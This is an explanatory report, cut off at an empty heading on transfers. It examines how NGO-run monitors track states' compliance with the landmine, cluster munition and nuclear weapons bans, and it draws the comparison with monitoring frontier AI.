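# Civil-society monitoring in place of state verification: weapons bans and frontier AI

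## What are these bans, and who checks that states keep them?

In civil-society monitoring, non-governmental bodies with no legal right of access collect and publish evidence on how states behave. Three weapons bans rely heavily on it: the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 (also called the Ottawa Convention), the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017. All three are part of humanitarian disarmament, the effort to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people, in which campaign groups play a leading role.

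None of the three treaties has its own inspectorate. Campaigners and independent researchers publish a yearly report on each treaty, covering both the governments that joined and those that refused. This arrangement also matters to people who want limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of the states where companies build these models might refuse to join a treaty on them, and someone would still have to monitor those states.

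### What the treaties forbid and require

An antipersonnel mine goes off when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near it, even decades after a war has ended. A state that joins the Mine Ban Treaty must at once stop using, making, stockpiling and transferring these mines. It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear the mined areas under its control, according to the preface to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). If it has the means, it must also help care for survivors. States may ask for more time to clear land, and they may keep a small number of mines for training deminers. The treaty does not cover mines meant for vehicles.

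The Convention on Cluster Munitions follows the same plan for weapons that open in flight and scatter many small bombs, called submunitions. Some of these fail to explode on landing and remain dangerous, much as mines do. States Parties (the states bound by a treaty) have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. Unlike the mine treaty, the convention also requires each State Party, under Article 21, to encourage states outside the treaty to join and to do its best to discourage them from using the weapon.

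The TPNW forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It also forbids them to help or encourage anyone else to do these things, or to let another state station nuclear weapons on their soil. Besides the nine nuclear-armed states, these further bans affect the umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons of their own and rely on an ally's for their defence. A nuclear-armed state that joined would have to take its weapons off operational status immediately and destroy them under an agreed plan, within the ten-year limit that members set in 2022. The treaty also requires help for people harmed by the use and testing of nuclear weapons.

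### Who belongs

On 1 November 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 States Parties. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left, citing the security situation in their region, and Lebanon has joined. That leaves 162, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) describes the five exits as the first in the treaty's history. Poland's exit took effect last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas never joined.

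Ukraine is still a State Party, but it has told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension. Even a state that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound until the conflict ends if it is at war when the six-month notice period expires.

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) put the membership at 124 countries in September 2026, which appears to include about a dozen that have signed but not ratified. The members held their Third Review Conference in Vientiane that month. A Cambodian official told Agence Kampuchea Presse that the conference condemned any use of the weapon by anyone (*Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use*, 2026).

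The TPNW is growing slowly. It had 74 States Parties and 25 signatories at the end of 2025, and 75 States Parties and 26 signatories when its first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, UN News reported in *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). No nuclear-armed state is among them. The conference closed on 4 December with a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence, Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The members also took nine decisions by consensus and agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

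### What checking the states agreed to

Verification means establishing whether a state keeps an obligation, usually through agreed measures such as declarations, inspections and sensors. The Mine Ban Treaty includes some of these measures. Under Article 7, each State Party must send the UN Secretary-General a transparency report within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and an update by 30 April every year. The report gives the number and type of mines in stock, the location of known or suspected minefields, the number of mines destroyed and the number kept for training. It also covers the closing or conversion of mine factories and the laws passed to carry out the ban. The state supplies all these figures itself, and Article 7 does not provide for anyone else to count the mines on site.

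Under Article 8, a State Party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can send it a request for clarification through the Secretary-General, along with the information behind the suspicion. The accused government has 28 days to answer. If it doesn't answer, or its answer is unsatisfactory, the government that asked can take the matter to the next Meeting of States Parties or seek a special meeting, which needs the support of a third of the members.

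The meeting first tries to agree by consensus on whether to go further. If it can't, a simple majority of the states present and voting can send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts, whether or not the accused government invites it. The team may stay in the country for up to 14 days and at any one site for up to seven. The government must let the team into places under its control where relevant facts could be expected, but it may set whatever conditions it thinks necessary to protect sensitive equipment, respect its constitutional rules on searches and property, and keep the team safe. Afterwards the meeting can ask the state to fix any problems by a set date, but it cannot impose penalties. On paper this is a real power of inspection, but more than two decades passed before States Parties used any part of the procedure.

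The cluster munition treaty keeps the yearly transparency report almost unchanged. It also keeps the request for clarification, the 28-day deadline for a reply and the referral to a Meeting of States Parties, but it leaves out the fact-finding mission. The meeting may suggest ways to settle the matter and may adopt further procedures if the members want them. Until they do, a government under suspicion faces a written request for clarification and a discussion at the meeting.

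The TPNW relies on an existing inspectorate for most of its members, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state must declare, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, whether it has or ever had nuclear weapons and whether any other state keeps them on its territory. It makes this declaration only once, and the treaty requires no general yearly report. States without nuclear weapons must also keep any IAEA safeguards they have already accepted, and those with no comprehensive safeguards agreement must conclude one.

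The treaty calls for a "competent international authority" to verify that any nuclear-armed state that joins has permanently eliminated its weapons. The members had not designated one when the Review Conference opened. This has made little practical difference so far, because no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty also has no counterpart to the mine treaty's Article 8. Instead, members who disagree about compliance are to consult one another, and a Meeting of States Parties can offer help.

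Chemical weapons and civil nuclear material are checked much more closely. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has permanent inspectors who visit declared sites, and any member can ask it for a short-notice inspection of a suspect place in another member state. The IAEA uses inspectors, cameras and seals to keep track of nuclear material. But a legal right of entry is of little use when inspectors cannot get in. By 2026 the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, Arete News reported, while Iran maintained that war had made inspections impossible.

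The procedures in all three bans apply only between members. A government that stays out doesn't have to file transparency reports or answer requests for clarification, and a government that leaves is soon in the same position. Much of the conduct that the treaties prohibit is by governments outside them. According to ABC News, the 2026 edition of the *Landmine Monitor* found new use of antipersonnel mines by the forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the mine ban treaty. The 2026 edition of Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* identified 43 states whose conduct in 2025 conflicted with the TPNW's prohibitions, and none of them had joined the treaty.

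### Four jobs inside one word

"Verification" covers at least four jobs, and a body with no right of access is much better placed for some than for others.

Detecting means noticing that something the treaty might forbid has happened. Outsiders can do this when a weapon leaves traces in public view. When mines injure people, hospitals, relatives and clearance teams know about it. The Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. Mines stored in a military depot injure nobody, so to learn about them outsiders depend largely on what the government chooses to declare, on leaks, or on the weapons turning up somewhere else.

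Attribution, which means tying the event to a particular actor, can fail even when the evidence of use is good. In the latest reporting period, the Landmine Monitor's researchers found evidence of new mine use on the Thai-Cambodian border but could not confirm who was responsible. An official mission with access to both sides' soldiers, weapons stores and records would have more evidence, though it might not settle the matter either.

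Judging means deciding whether the conduct breaks the rule. Lack of access often matters less here, because the facts may be public and the dispute may be about the law. Ukraine announced its suspension openly, and anyone can check whether the treaty has a clause that permits it. Threats are harder to judge. The nuclear researchers noted aggressive talk about nuclear weapons in some nuclear-armed states during 2025 and concluded that none of it amounted to a threat of use under the TPNW. A lawyer could disagree with them without any new information. A non-governmental body also cannot make its judgment binding. If a state is outside the treaty, there is no legal breach to find, and the body can conclude at most that the conduct would be a breach if the state were a member.

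Responding means taking action, such as demanding an explanation, sending a mission, cutting off aid or imposing sanctions. These powers belong to governments. Campaigners can publish, lobby and embarrass, and they can give a willing government the material for a formal complaint, but they cannot file one themselves.

So a body without access rights can try to detect violations, attribute them, judge them unofficially, and prompt others to respond. Near-total bans make this work easier than limits would, because a researcher does not need to know how many weapons a State Party has used or made. Any at all would be a breach, apart from the few mines kept for training and similar exceptions.

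### How campaigners took on the work

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, including Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group (now MAG) and Handicap International. They worked in mined countries or with people injured by mines, and had information that governments lacked. Diplomats came to rely on the campaign's data while negotiating the treaty, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's own history. The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa on 3 December 1997, and the campaign shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams.

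After the treaty was signed, nobody was systematically tracking whether governments joined it and did what they had promised. The campaign created the Landmine Monitor in June 1998 to do this. The first report came out in May 1999, in time for the first Meeting of States Parties, and the researchers have published one each year since, before the diplomats meet.

In November 2008, weeks before the Convention on Cluster Munitions opened for signature, the same team decided to cover that treaty too. It published a first study in 2009 and the first yearly Cluster Munition Monitor in November 2010, according to Landmine Monitor (2019). A single research programme, called the Monitor, has produced both reports ever since.

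The preface to the 2025 report calls the Monitor the "de facto monitoring regime for both treaties", but also says it is "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". Both descriptions are fair. The Monitor is the only body that has tried to follow every country's conduct under the two treaties year after year, so the work has fallen to it by default. But it has no powers, and it gathers mostly public information. The preface goes further and credits the Monitor with putting "civil society-based verification" into practice. "Verification" is a generous word here, because the Monitor cannot enter a depot or require an answer.

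The Monitor is not wholly independent of the states it watches, either, because some of them help fund it. Its ten listed donors in 2025 were nine governments and the Holy See, and all but the United States belong to the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States paid specifically for research on matters such as contamination, casualties and clearance, not for the work on ban policy. The Monitor says its donors are not responsible for the content and do not necessarily endorse it.

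A different organisation, the humanitarian and mine-clearance group Norwegian People's Aid, launched the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* in 2018 and still manages it. Outside contributors include the Federation of American Scientists, an American research group that estimates the size of nuclear arsenals, and staff of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Austria's foreign ministry funded the 2026 edition. Norwegian People's Aid calls the Ban Monitor a research project and assesses 197 states mainly against the TPNW, whether or not they have joined it. The first edition appeared more than two years before the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

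## How does the Landmine Monitor gather its evidence?

The Landmine Monitor's researchers have no right of access, so they rely on what governments file, what officials are willing to tell them, and what other people have seen, photographed or posted online. The 2025 edition, the 27th, is a useful example. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines published it in December 2025 and the next edition on 24 November 2026.

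### From research to print

Three small teams wrote the 2025 edition. Five people covered ban policy (who uses, makes, transfers and stores mines), six covered impact (contaminated land, clearance, casualties and help for survivors), and one covered funding. More than a dozen other researchers, helped by local campaigners, sent in material on more than 30 countries, so most countries had no researcher of their own.

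The teams researched from January to October, updating the Monitor's online country profiles throughout. Most figures on casualties and clearance cover the calendar year 2024, while the findings on mine use cover mid-2024 to October 2025. Editing took place in October and November. On 3 November, shortly before the report went to the printer, Senegal asked for three more years to clear its mines, and the editors included the request. ICBL-CMC, formed in 2011 when the mine campaign merged with its cluster munition counterpart, released the report on 1 December, the day the States Parties opened their yearly meeting in Geneva (ICBL-CMC, 2025). The UN's disarmament research institute hosted the launch, according to UN News (2025).

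A Monitoring and Research Committee reviews the content before publication. Five NGOs sat on it in 2025: Human Rights Watch, Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International), DanChurchAid, Mines Action Canada and the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines. The leaders of the three teams and senior campaign staff also took part. In its preface, the Monitor invites corrections from governments and anyone else, and describes itself as a system that its staff keep updating.

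The Monitor's researchers sometimes go on field missions, but it doesn't send them into danger or report from war zones. This is a serious restriction, because the heaviest new mine-laying happens in wars. For those places, the researchers depend on soldiers' own posts, clearance crews who arrive later, and organisations that do send people in.

### Where the information comes from

The first source for States Parties is the transparency report that each must submit every year under Article 7. The researchers compare each year's figures with the next. Sri Lanka, for example, reported 7,339 mines kept for training in 2023 and then reported using up 2,304 of them. That should have left 5,035, but its next declaration gave 6,121. The researchers noted that Sri Lanka may have acquired more mines without reporting them. They can find inconsistencies in a government's reports this way, but they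 can't determine how many mines it actually has.

The Monitor also depends on getting states' transparency reports. Tuvalu's first report has been due since August 2012. In September 2025, the UN's online database of these reports had technical problems, so the researchers could not properly update the section on reporting in that year's edition.

The Monitor's researchers also send questionnaires to national mine-action centres, UN staff and clearance groups, and question diplomats at treaty meetings. At the June 2024 meetings, they interviewed Ukraine's delegation about an investigation into its own forces. Some governments keep useful records. Colombia's official database lists 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024 and attributes most of them to a particular group, including 708 to dissidents of the FARC guerrilla movement. The database leaves 77 incidents unattributed for lack of evidence,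 and the Monitor reports them as unattributed.

The Monitor relies more on local organisations where a government says little. In Iran, the editor of a local human rights group told the Monitor by email that the Revolutionary Guards lay mines in the border province of Sistan-Balochistan and move them from time to time. In Myanmar, the Karen Human Rights Group submits a list of incidents each year, and some villagers who spoke to it withheld the names of their communities for their own safety. The researchers also use the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project, a database of violent incidents compiled largely from news reports. Readers can check the public statements and news stories cited in the footnotes, but they have to take emails and conversations with unnamed border residents on trust.

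### How the researchers establish new use

A mine that explodes in 2025 may have been in the ground for decades, so an injury alone doesn't prove new use. The researchers need some sign that somebody laid the mine recently, and then some reason to attribute it to a particular army or armed group.

In Iran, the evidence that suggests mines were laid recently comes mostly from the victims' routines. Farmers, porters and fuel carriers stepped on mines while doing ordinary work in and between their communities, and residents reported that explosions tended to follow Revolutionary Guard activity. The researchers take this as an indication of recent placement, but add that it is hard to know when the mines were laid. Their caution is justified because heavy rain can carry old mines onto a safe path, as the South Korean military has warned about mines from North Korea.

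North Korea's mine-laying has eyewitnesses, but they belong to the opposing army. South Korean authorities reported seeing North Korean soldiers lay mines around guard posts near a cross-border railway from December 2023, and on the three roads through the Demilitarized Zone in April 2024. They also reported explosions that killed or injured soldiers laying the mines.

The researchers show how sure they are mainly through their wording. In the summary of the 2025 findings, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines stated outright that Russia and Myanmar had used mines extensively. For Iran and North Korea, it wrote that reports indicated use, and for Ukraine, that there were "increasing indications" of use on an unclear scale. It wrote that Thailand had accused Cambodia of using mines, which Cambodia denied.

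However, these words don't form a strict scale. The full report's section on mine use opens by saying that the Monitor "identified" new use by Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine. The evidence for these five cases isn't equally strong, though that sentence alone would suggest it is. The case against Iran rests largely on accounts from residents and rights groups, while the case against Russia includes its soldiers' own videos.

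The researchers are sometimes deliberately less specific about armed groups. They grouped the countries in and around Africa's Sahel region together because reporting was thin and incidents seemed sporadic and were hard to verify on the ground. In Pakistan, they reported new use by armed groups even though the press consistently failed to say which ones had laid the mines.

### Russian mines in Ukraine

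Although Russia has not joined the treaty and does not have to give its members information, the 2025 Landmine Monitor states that Russian forces have used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since they invaded on 24 February 2022.

The researchers start by identifying the mines. Deminers and soldiers in Ukraine post photographs of what they find, and specialists can name a mine from its shape, casing and markings. The team checks these features against technical references such as *Jane's Mines and Mine Clearance*, then works out which army could have laid each type. The Russian and Ukrainian armies inherited many of the same Soviet weapons, so the mines that help show who laid them are the types only Russia has.

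| Mine types | What sets them off | What the type says about the user |
|---|---|---|
| PMN-4 | Pressure | Russia first displayed it in 1993; Ukraine never stockpiled it |
| POM-3 | Vibration from footsteps | Russia first displayed it in 2021; Ukraine has neither the mine nor its launcher |
| PMN-2 | Pressure | Ukraine destroyed its stock in 2003 |
| POM-2, POM-2R | Tripwire | Ukraine destroyed its stock in 2018 |
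| PFM-1, PFM-1S | Pressure | Both countries stockpile it |
| OZM-72 | Tripwire, or a soldier's command | Soviet or Russian make |
| MON-50, MON-90, MON-100, MON-200 | Tripwire, or a soldier's command | Soviet or Russian make |
| MOB | Several options, including a soldier's command | Russian make; Ukrainian forces displayed one in 2022 that they said they had captured |

Manufacturing dates also provide evidence. Markings on a delivery canister found with POM-3 mines showed that it was made in 2021, so it could not have come from old Soviet stock. Ukraine had no supply of its own.

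Both Russia and Ukraine have the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that rockets, helicopters or drones can scatter, so other evidence is needed to show which side used it. In posts from late 2023 into 2025, Russian forces confirmed that they use drones to lay PFM-1, POM-2 and PMN-4 mines. In June 2025 Human Rights Watch reported that it had verified footage of drones dropping PFM-1 mines on residential areas of Kherson, taken from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military. It also interviewed injured civilians, one of whom said that some of the mines came down in plastic bags, possibly to disguise them. The Monitor could cite this work without sending anyone to Kherson.

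Ownership of a mine type is good evidence of who laid it, but it isn't conclusive, because armies capture and reuse each other's weapons. Ukrainian forces could in principle have captured and laid a single PMN-4 found in a Ukrainian field. That explanation becomes much less likely when many crews find the same types and Russian soldiers film themselves laying them. The evidence is therefore weaker for any one minefield than for the whole pattern.

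Six of the 13 mine types (the MOB, the four MON models and the OZM-72) can be set off either by a soldier who watches and detonates the mine on command, or by the victim, through a tripwire or vibration sensor. The treaty prohibits only the second use. A photograph of one of these mines therefore proves little about banned use unless it also shows how the mine was rigged. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines explains this in its notes on each type but counts all 13 in the headline figure. The other seven types would be enough to support the finding that Russia uses antipersonnel mines.

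The Monitor's researchers write that it is not possible to systematically document, survey and attribute mine use in Ukraine with the available evidence and no access to areas of active fighting. They call Russia's use "extensive" but don't say who laid each minefield or estimate how many mines Russia has laid, a count that a ban doesn't require.

### Myanmar, a closed country

The Monitor has reported mine use by Myanmar's armed forces every year since its first edition in 1999. Much of the recent evidence comes from armed groups that photograph what they capture when they overrun army positions. The Monitor's researchers found pictures of captured Myanmar-made mines for every month from January 2022 to August 2025, from almost every part of the country. At a meeting in the capital in July 2019, a defence ministry official also told the Monitor that soldiers lay mines around their positions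 when their numbers are small, and around infrastructure such as microwave towers.

It is harder to determine who is responsible for a particular explosion. Media close to the army publish incidents they blame on its opponents, and media close to the opposition do the reverse. Very few outlets on the two sides publish the same incidents. The armed groups also now hold large numbers of captured army mines, so a Myanmar-made mine is weaker evidence than before that the army was responsible.

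### Who counts as a producer

More than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. The 2025 edition lists 12 producers, none of them a State Party. Only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. The Monitor keeps the other eight (China, Cuba, Vietnam, Singapore, North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and Armenia) on the list because they haven't promised not to produce mines in future.

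This rule makes the list partly a record of policy, so a country can join or leave it without anyone seeing a factory open or close. Singapore's only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business, but the government has made no such commitment, so Singapore stays on the list. The United States came off the list in 2014, went back on in 2020 after the Trump administration reversed its policy, and came off again after a new prohibition in June 2022.

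The rule is practical because outsiders can rarely prove that a production line has shut for good, but they can easily find out whether a government has renounced production. It also puts the burden on the government, which can get off the list by making a public commitment. But a casual reader may take "producer" to mean that a country is making mines today, when two-thirds of the countries listed have no known current production.

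Finding that a country is actively producing mines requires more evidence. For India, the researchers searched a public procurement database every year. Between 2016 and 2023 they found tenders from the state-owned company Munitions India Limited for components of three mine types. One tender for parts of the M-14 mine was due to run until March 2024. In tenders from late 2024 and early 2025, they found none of the parts that a factory must order well ahead of production. They reported this too, but India remained among the four active producers.

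The Monitor lists South Korea as "actively producing or developing" antipersonnel mines on different grounds. The country's last known production was in 2011. Its defence ministry, answering information requests from the Korean group World Without War, said that no company in the country had made the mines from 2020 to 2023, but officials did not answer the same question in 2025. By then a company called Korea Defense Industry had shown an artillery-delivered mine at an arms fair, and the defence procurement agency's budget indicated that mass production would begin in 2030 or 2031. The category therefore covers both a country with a weapon still in exploratory development and Russia, whose new mines are already on the battlefield.

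The list leaves out Ukraine, a State Party, even though the same chapter describes social media posts that suggest workshops there are making mines for drones to drop.

### Stockpiles

The Monitor's evidence is weakest on stockpiles, which leave few public traces. For States Parties, it uses the governments' own declarations. It estimated that as many as 30 of the 31 states outside the treaty in 2025 had held stocks, and that the total for these states might now be below 50 million mines. Russia had the most at 26.5 million, followed by Pakistan with an estimated 6 million.

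The Monitor's estimate of the mines held by states outside the treaty has fallen by more than two-thirds from about 160 million in 1999, but much of that drop may come from a single statement by China. The Monitor once estimated China's stock at 110 million. In 2014 China told the researchers that it had "less than" five million. They don't know how China arrived at that figure, or whether it counted scatterable mines individually or counted only their containers, and nobody outside China can say how many of the 110 million mines ever existed. If the 1999 total included the old estimate for China, replacing that estimate accounts for most of the decline.

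### Counting casualties

The Monitor defines a casualty as a person killed or injured by an explosive device set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. This excludes people hurt by bombs detonated by remote control. The Monitor also excludes people hurt during cluster munition attacks, whom it reports in its sister publication, but it includes people hurt later by submunitions that failed to explode during the attack. It does not count relatives and others who suffer indirectly.

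The headline total is therefore wider than the treaty. Of the 6,279 casualties recorded for 2024, about a quarter came from factory-made antipersonnel mines.

| Device | Casualties recorded for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Factory-made antipersonnel mines | 1,540 |
| Improvised mines | 2,077 |
| Antivehicle mines | 157 |
| Mines of unspecified type | 761 |
| Remnants of cluster munitions | 58 |
| Other explosive remnants of war | 1,431 |
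| Unknown device | 255 |

Improvised mines are home-made devices that the victim sets off. The treaty bans them if a person's weight or touch is enough to detonate them. After an explosion, the researchers usually can't tell how sensitive the device was, so they put all improvised mines in one category and explain that most of them probably work as banned antipersonnel mines.

They also leave other gaps in the data visible. Nine people in the 2024 data have no recorded outcome, and the researchers list them separately from the dead and the injured. Percentages often cover only the cases where the relevant fact is known. Civilians were 86% of all recorded casualties in 2024, but 90% of those whose status was known. Children were 46% of civilian casualties whose age was known, or 1,701 of roughly 3,700 people. Nearly 1,700 other civilians had no recorded age.

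These distinctions tend to get lost when others retell the findings. UN News quoted the leader of the impact team giving the civilian share simply as 90% of casualties. For 2025, MAG put civilians at 84% of all victims. As MAG worded it, that figure should be compared with 86%. A reader who compared it with 90% might wrongly conclude that the civilian share had fallen by six points.

Merging the sources is laborious because one explosion may appear in a newspaper, a conflict database and an aid group's records, with the village spelled differently in each. Anyone combining them has to compare dates, places and victims to avoid counting the same person twice. In Myanmar, undercounting is at least as great a danger, since a count based on one side's media would miss most of what the other side published.

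Casualty counts can change a lot late in the year's research, as the count for 2025 did. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) gave figures for 40 countries while research was still under way. The two highest were 1,602 casualties for Syria and 745 for Myanmar. By November, after five more months of research, Syria's figure was unchanged but Myanmar's had risen to 1,891, the highest of any country, ABC News reported.

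The final total in the 2026 edition was at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, about 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020, when the Monitor recorded 7,093. The total excludes any casualties that never reached the Monitor's database, which limits its accuracy. New use, production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines contributed to the toll, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Syria's casualties rose by more than half as people went home after the fall of the Assad government. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country for the third year in a row, although its number fell slightly from 2,029. One of the report's co-authors told ABC News that almost two-thirds of Myanmar's townships now had some contamination. Worldwide, at least 65 states and other areas had confirmed or suspected contamination by antipersonnel mines, and the amount of land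 cleared or otherwise released as safe fell in 2025, MAG reported.

### Can a campaign be a fair witness?

A government outside the treaty could fairly object that a political opponent is keeping the record of its conduct. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which publishes the Monitor, exists to get every country into the treaty. In 2025 it presented a petition with more than 80,000 signatures against the five European withdrawals, and its researchers reported on those withdrawals the same year. The commitment also shows in places in the report's wording, as when the section on production introduces the evidence from Ukraine with the word "disturbingly".

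The review committee only partly addresses this. Its members all come from the campaign's staff, the Monitor's own team leaders or NGOs active on the issue. Mark Hiznay sat on the committee for Human Rights Watch and was also one of the five researchers on ban policy. Human Rights Watch's investigations also provide much of the evidence on Ukraine. These reviewers know the subject well and should catch a misidentified mine, but they are less likely to question an assumption that the whole movement shares.

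Governments pay for much of the Monitor's work, but the United States could fund only research on topics other than ban policy. This formally kept American money away from the team that judges American policy. The separation is not complete, because money for casualty research may free up other funds for the rest of the report. Some of the reviewing NGOs also have an interest in government funding. Humanity & Inclusion and DanChurchAid both run mine-action programmes, and international NGOs received 67% of international mine-action funding in 2024.

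The Monitor's findings are a better test of its independence from donors. The 2025 edition reports that the United States, a donor, announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, the first transfers between states that the Monitor had conclusively documented since it began. Seven of the other nine listed donors had expressed concern about the transfers, which made the announcement easier to report. The findings on Ukraine are stronger evidence of independence. All nine donor governments had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine or expressed concern about it, so a campaign that wanted to please them could have written about Russia alone. The Monitor also reported evidence against Ukraine in the same chapter, and stated that Ukraine and Greece, both States Parties, were violating the treaty by failing to destroy their stocks on time.

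A sceptical government can also check much of the evidence itself. The chapter on ban policy has more than 250 footnotes, many of them linked to the original post, statement or tender. Russia could dispute the identification of a POM-3 mine, for example, by explaining what else the object in the photograph might be.

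## How does the Cluster Munition Monitor document states outside the ban?

The research programme behind the Landmine Monitor also produces the Cluster Munition Monitor, using the same mix of questionnaires, public documents and photographs. Cluster munitions are in some ways easier to document than mines. One person can bury a mine by hand, but scattering submunitions usually takes a rocket launcher, a large gun or an aircraft. Few non-state armed groups have done so, so the suspects are mostly national armed forces. An attack also leaves behind the empty shell or rocket and any submunitions that failed to explode. Armies buy these weapons in bulk, and the contracts and export notices sometimes become public.

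Almost all the banned conduct the Monitor's researchers find is by governments outside the convention. The 2026 edition, published on 8 September, found no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state after joining, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026).

### Evidence of use

Researchers start with the weapon remains found after an attack. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) describes an attack on Darat Izza, in north-western Syria, on 27 November 2024. The rescue organisation Syrian Civil Defence found the remains of 300-millimetre 9M55K rockets and two types of submunition. The remains were enough to identify the weapon, but it was difficult to tell from them whether Syrian or Russian forces had fired it, because the two were allies and both were attacking the area.

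Markings sometimes help trace a weapon to its source. Media coverage of Ukrainian gun crews showed 155-millimetre cluster shells with markings from US production in the 1980s and 1990s, consistent with the US announcement that it was sending such shells.

The pattern of a strike is useful too, since a cluster munition makes many small impacts instead of one large crater. The Open Source Munitions Portal is an online archive of weapon photographs with expert notes. Its entry on the 2026 war with Iran, OSMP (2026), explains that Iranian ballistic missiles, for example, release their bomblets at high altitude during the final descent, which spreads them across a large area.

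A single submunition is weaker evidence than it used to be. In Ukraine, soldiers now remove submunitions from their containers and drop them one at a time from small drones. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* (2026) describes drones that drop submunitions and other weapons as a growing threat and a major change in the country's contamination. A lone unexploded submunition with no rocket or shell casing nearby may therefore have come from a drone.

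Some governments supply the evidence themselves. Ukraine does not deny using cluster munitions. Thailand's army appeared to admit using them against Cambodia in July 2025, just as the researchers were finishing that year's edition. That edition listed the case under "reported or alleged use", and the 2026 edition lists Thailand as a user without qualification.

Myanmar's government told the UN that its weapons do not meet the convention's definition of cluster munitions. The Monitor's researchers have photographs of remnants from a January 2024 airstrike on a village in Rakhine state and reports of many other attacks. They conclude that the air force has been dropping a home-produced cluster bomb since 2022. To settle this kind of dispute, outsiders need to know how the weapon works as well as where it fell.

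The Monitor's 2026 edition separates what its researchers confirmed from what they only heard about. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German version of the main findings, describes the cases.

| Status in the 2026 edition | Cases |
|---|---|
| Use confirmed, user named | Russia and Ukraine in their war; Myanmar; Thailand in Cambodia; Iran in Israel |
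| Use confirmed, user unknown | Northern Mali, May 2026 |
| Reports that the Monitor could not verify | Israel in Lebanon; Israel and/or the United States in Iran; Pakistan in Afghanistan; Houthi forces in Israel |

It is still not known who was responsible in Mali. Mali belongs to the convention, so if its forces were found responsible, it would be the first confirmed use of cluster munitions by a State Party.

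The Monitor's researchers do not always separate unverified claims from findings. In 2025 they wrote that they could not verify reports of Ukrainian cluster munition attacks inside Russia, although Ukraine's special forces had posted a video that appeared to show one in the Kursk region. But a table in the same edition lists Russia among the places where Ukraine has used the weapon, so a reader who looked only at the table would think the researchers had verified its use there.

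### Evidence of production

The Monitor lists producers of cluster munitions by much the same rule as for mines, keeping a country on the list until it promises to stop for good. Production includes loading and packing submunitions into a shell, and altering a weapon's delivery system to make it work better in combat. Türkiye told the convention's president in 2021 that it had not produced any cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to. The researchers kept it on the list because it had stated an intention but had not pledged to stop for good.

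The 2026 list has 18 countries, and the researchers found evidence of new production in nine of them: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. A year earlier, they had written that Israel, Poland and Romania indicated no active production. Keeping apparently inactive producers on the list therefore has some practical value.

South Korea provided the most direct evidence. In June 2025, in response to another information request from World Without War, its defence ministry confirmed that a contractor had produced cluster munitions in 2024. The ministry refused to say which types.

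Budgets show plans earlier but in less detail, and a government can close off this source by publishing less. The US Army budgeted more than $600 million for 2022 to 2029 to develop replacements for its older 155-millimetre cluster shells. The researchers followed this work through yearly budget documents until those for fiscal year 2025 stopped giving details of one of the replacement programmes.

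Arms fairs are a useful source of evidence because companies show buyers what they sell. At the Eurosatory fair in Paris in June 2024, the Omega Research Foundation, which studies the arms trade, photographed South Korean submunitions on display and Indian brochures for 155-millimetre cluster shells. France belongs to the convention, and the organisers closed the stands after Amnesty International's French branch alerted them. A display shows that a company is offering a weapon for sale, but not whether its factory is already producing the weapon or waiting for an order.

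Closed states sometimes publicize their weapons tests as well. North Korea tested missiles with cluster warheads twice in April 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Tests Missiles with Cluster Munitions*. South Korea's military reported that the missiles in the second test flew about 90 miles, and North Korea's state news agency said the aim was to check the warhead's "characteristics and power". A public test is good evidence that a country is developing such a weapon, though state media have a motive to exaggerate how well it works.

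The researchers can also take years to add a state to the list. They added Ukraine in 2026, after re-examining evidence that it had tested a missile with a cluster warhead in 2019.

### Evidence of transfers

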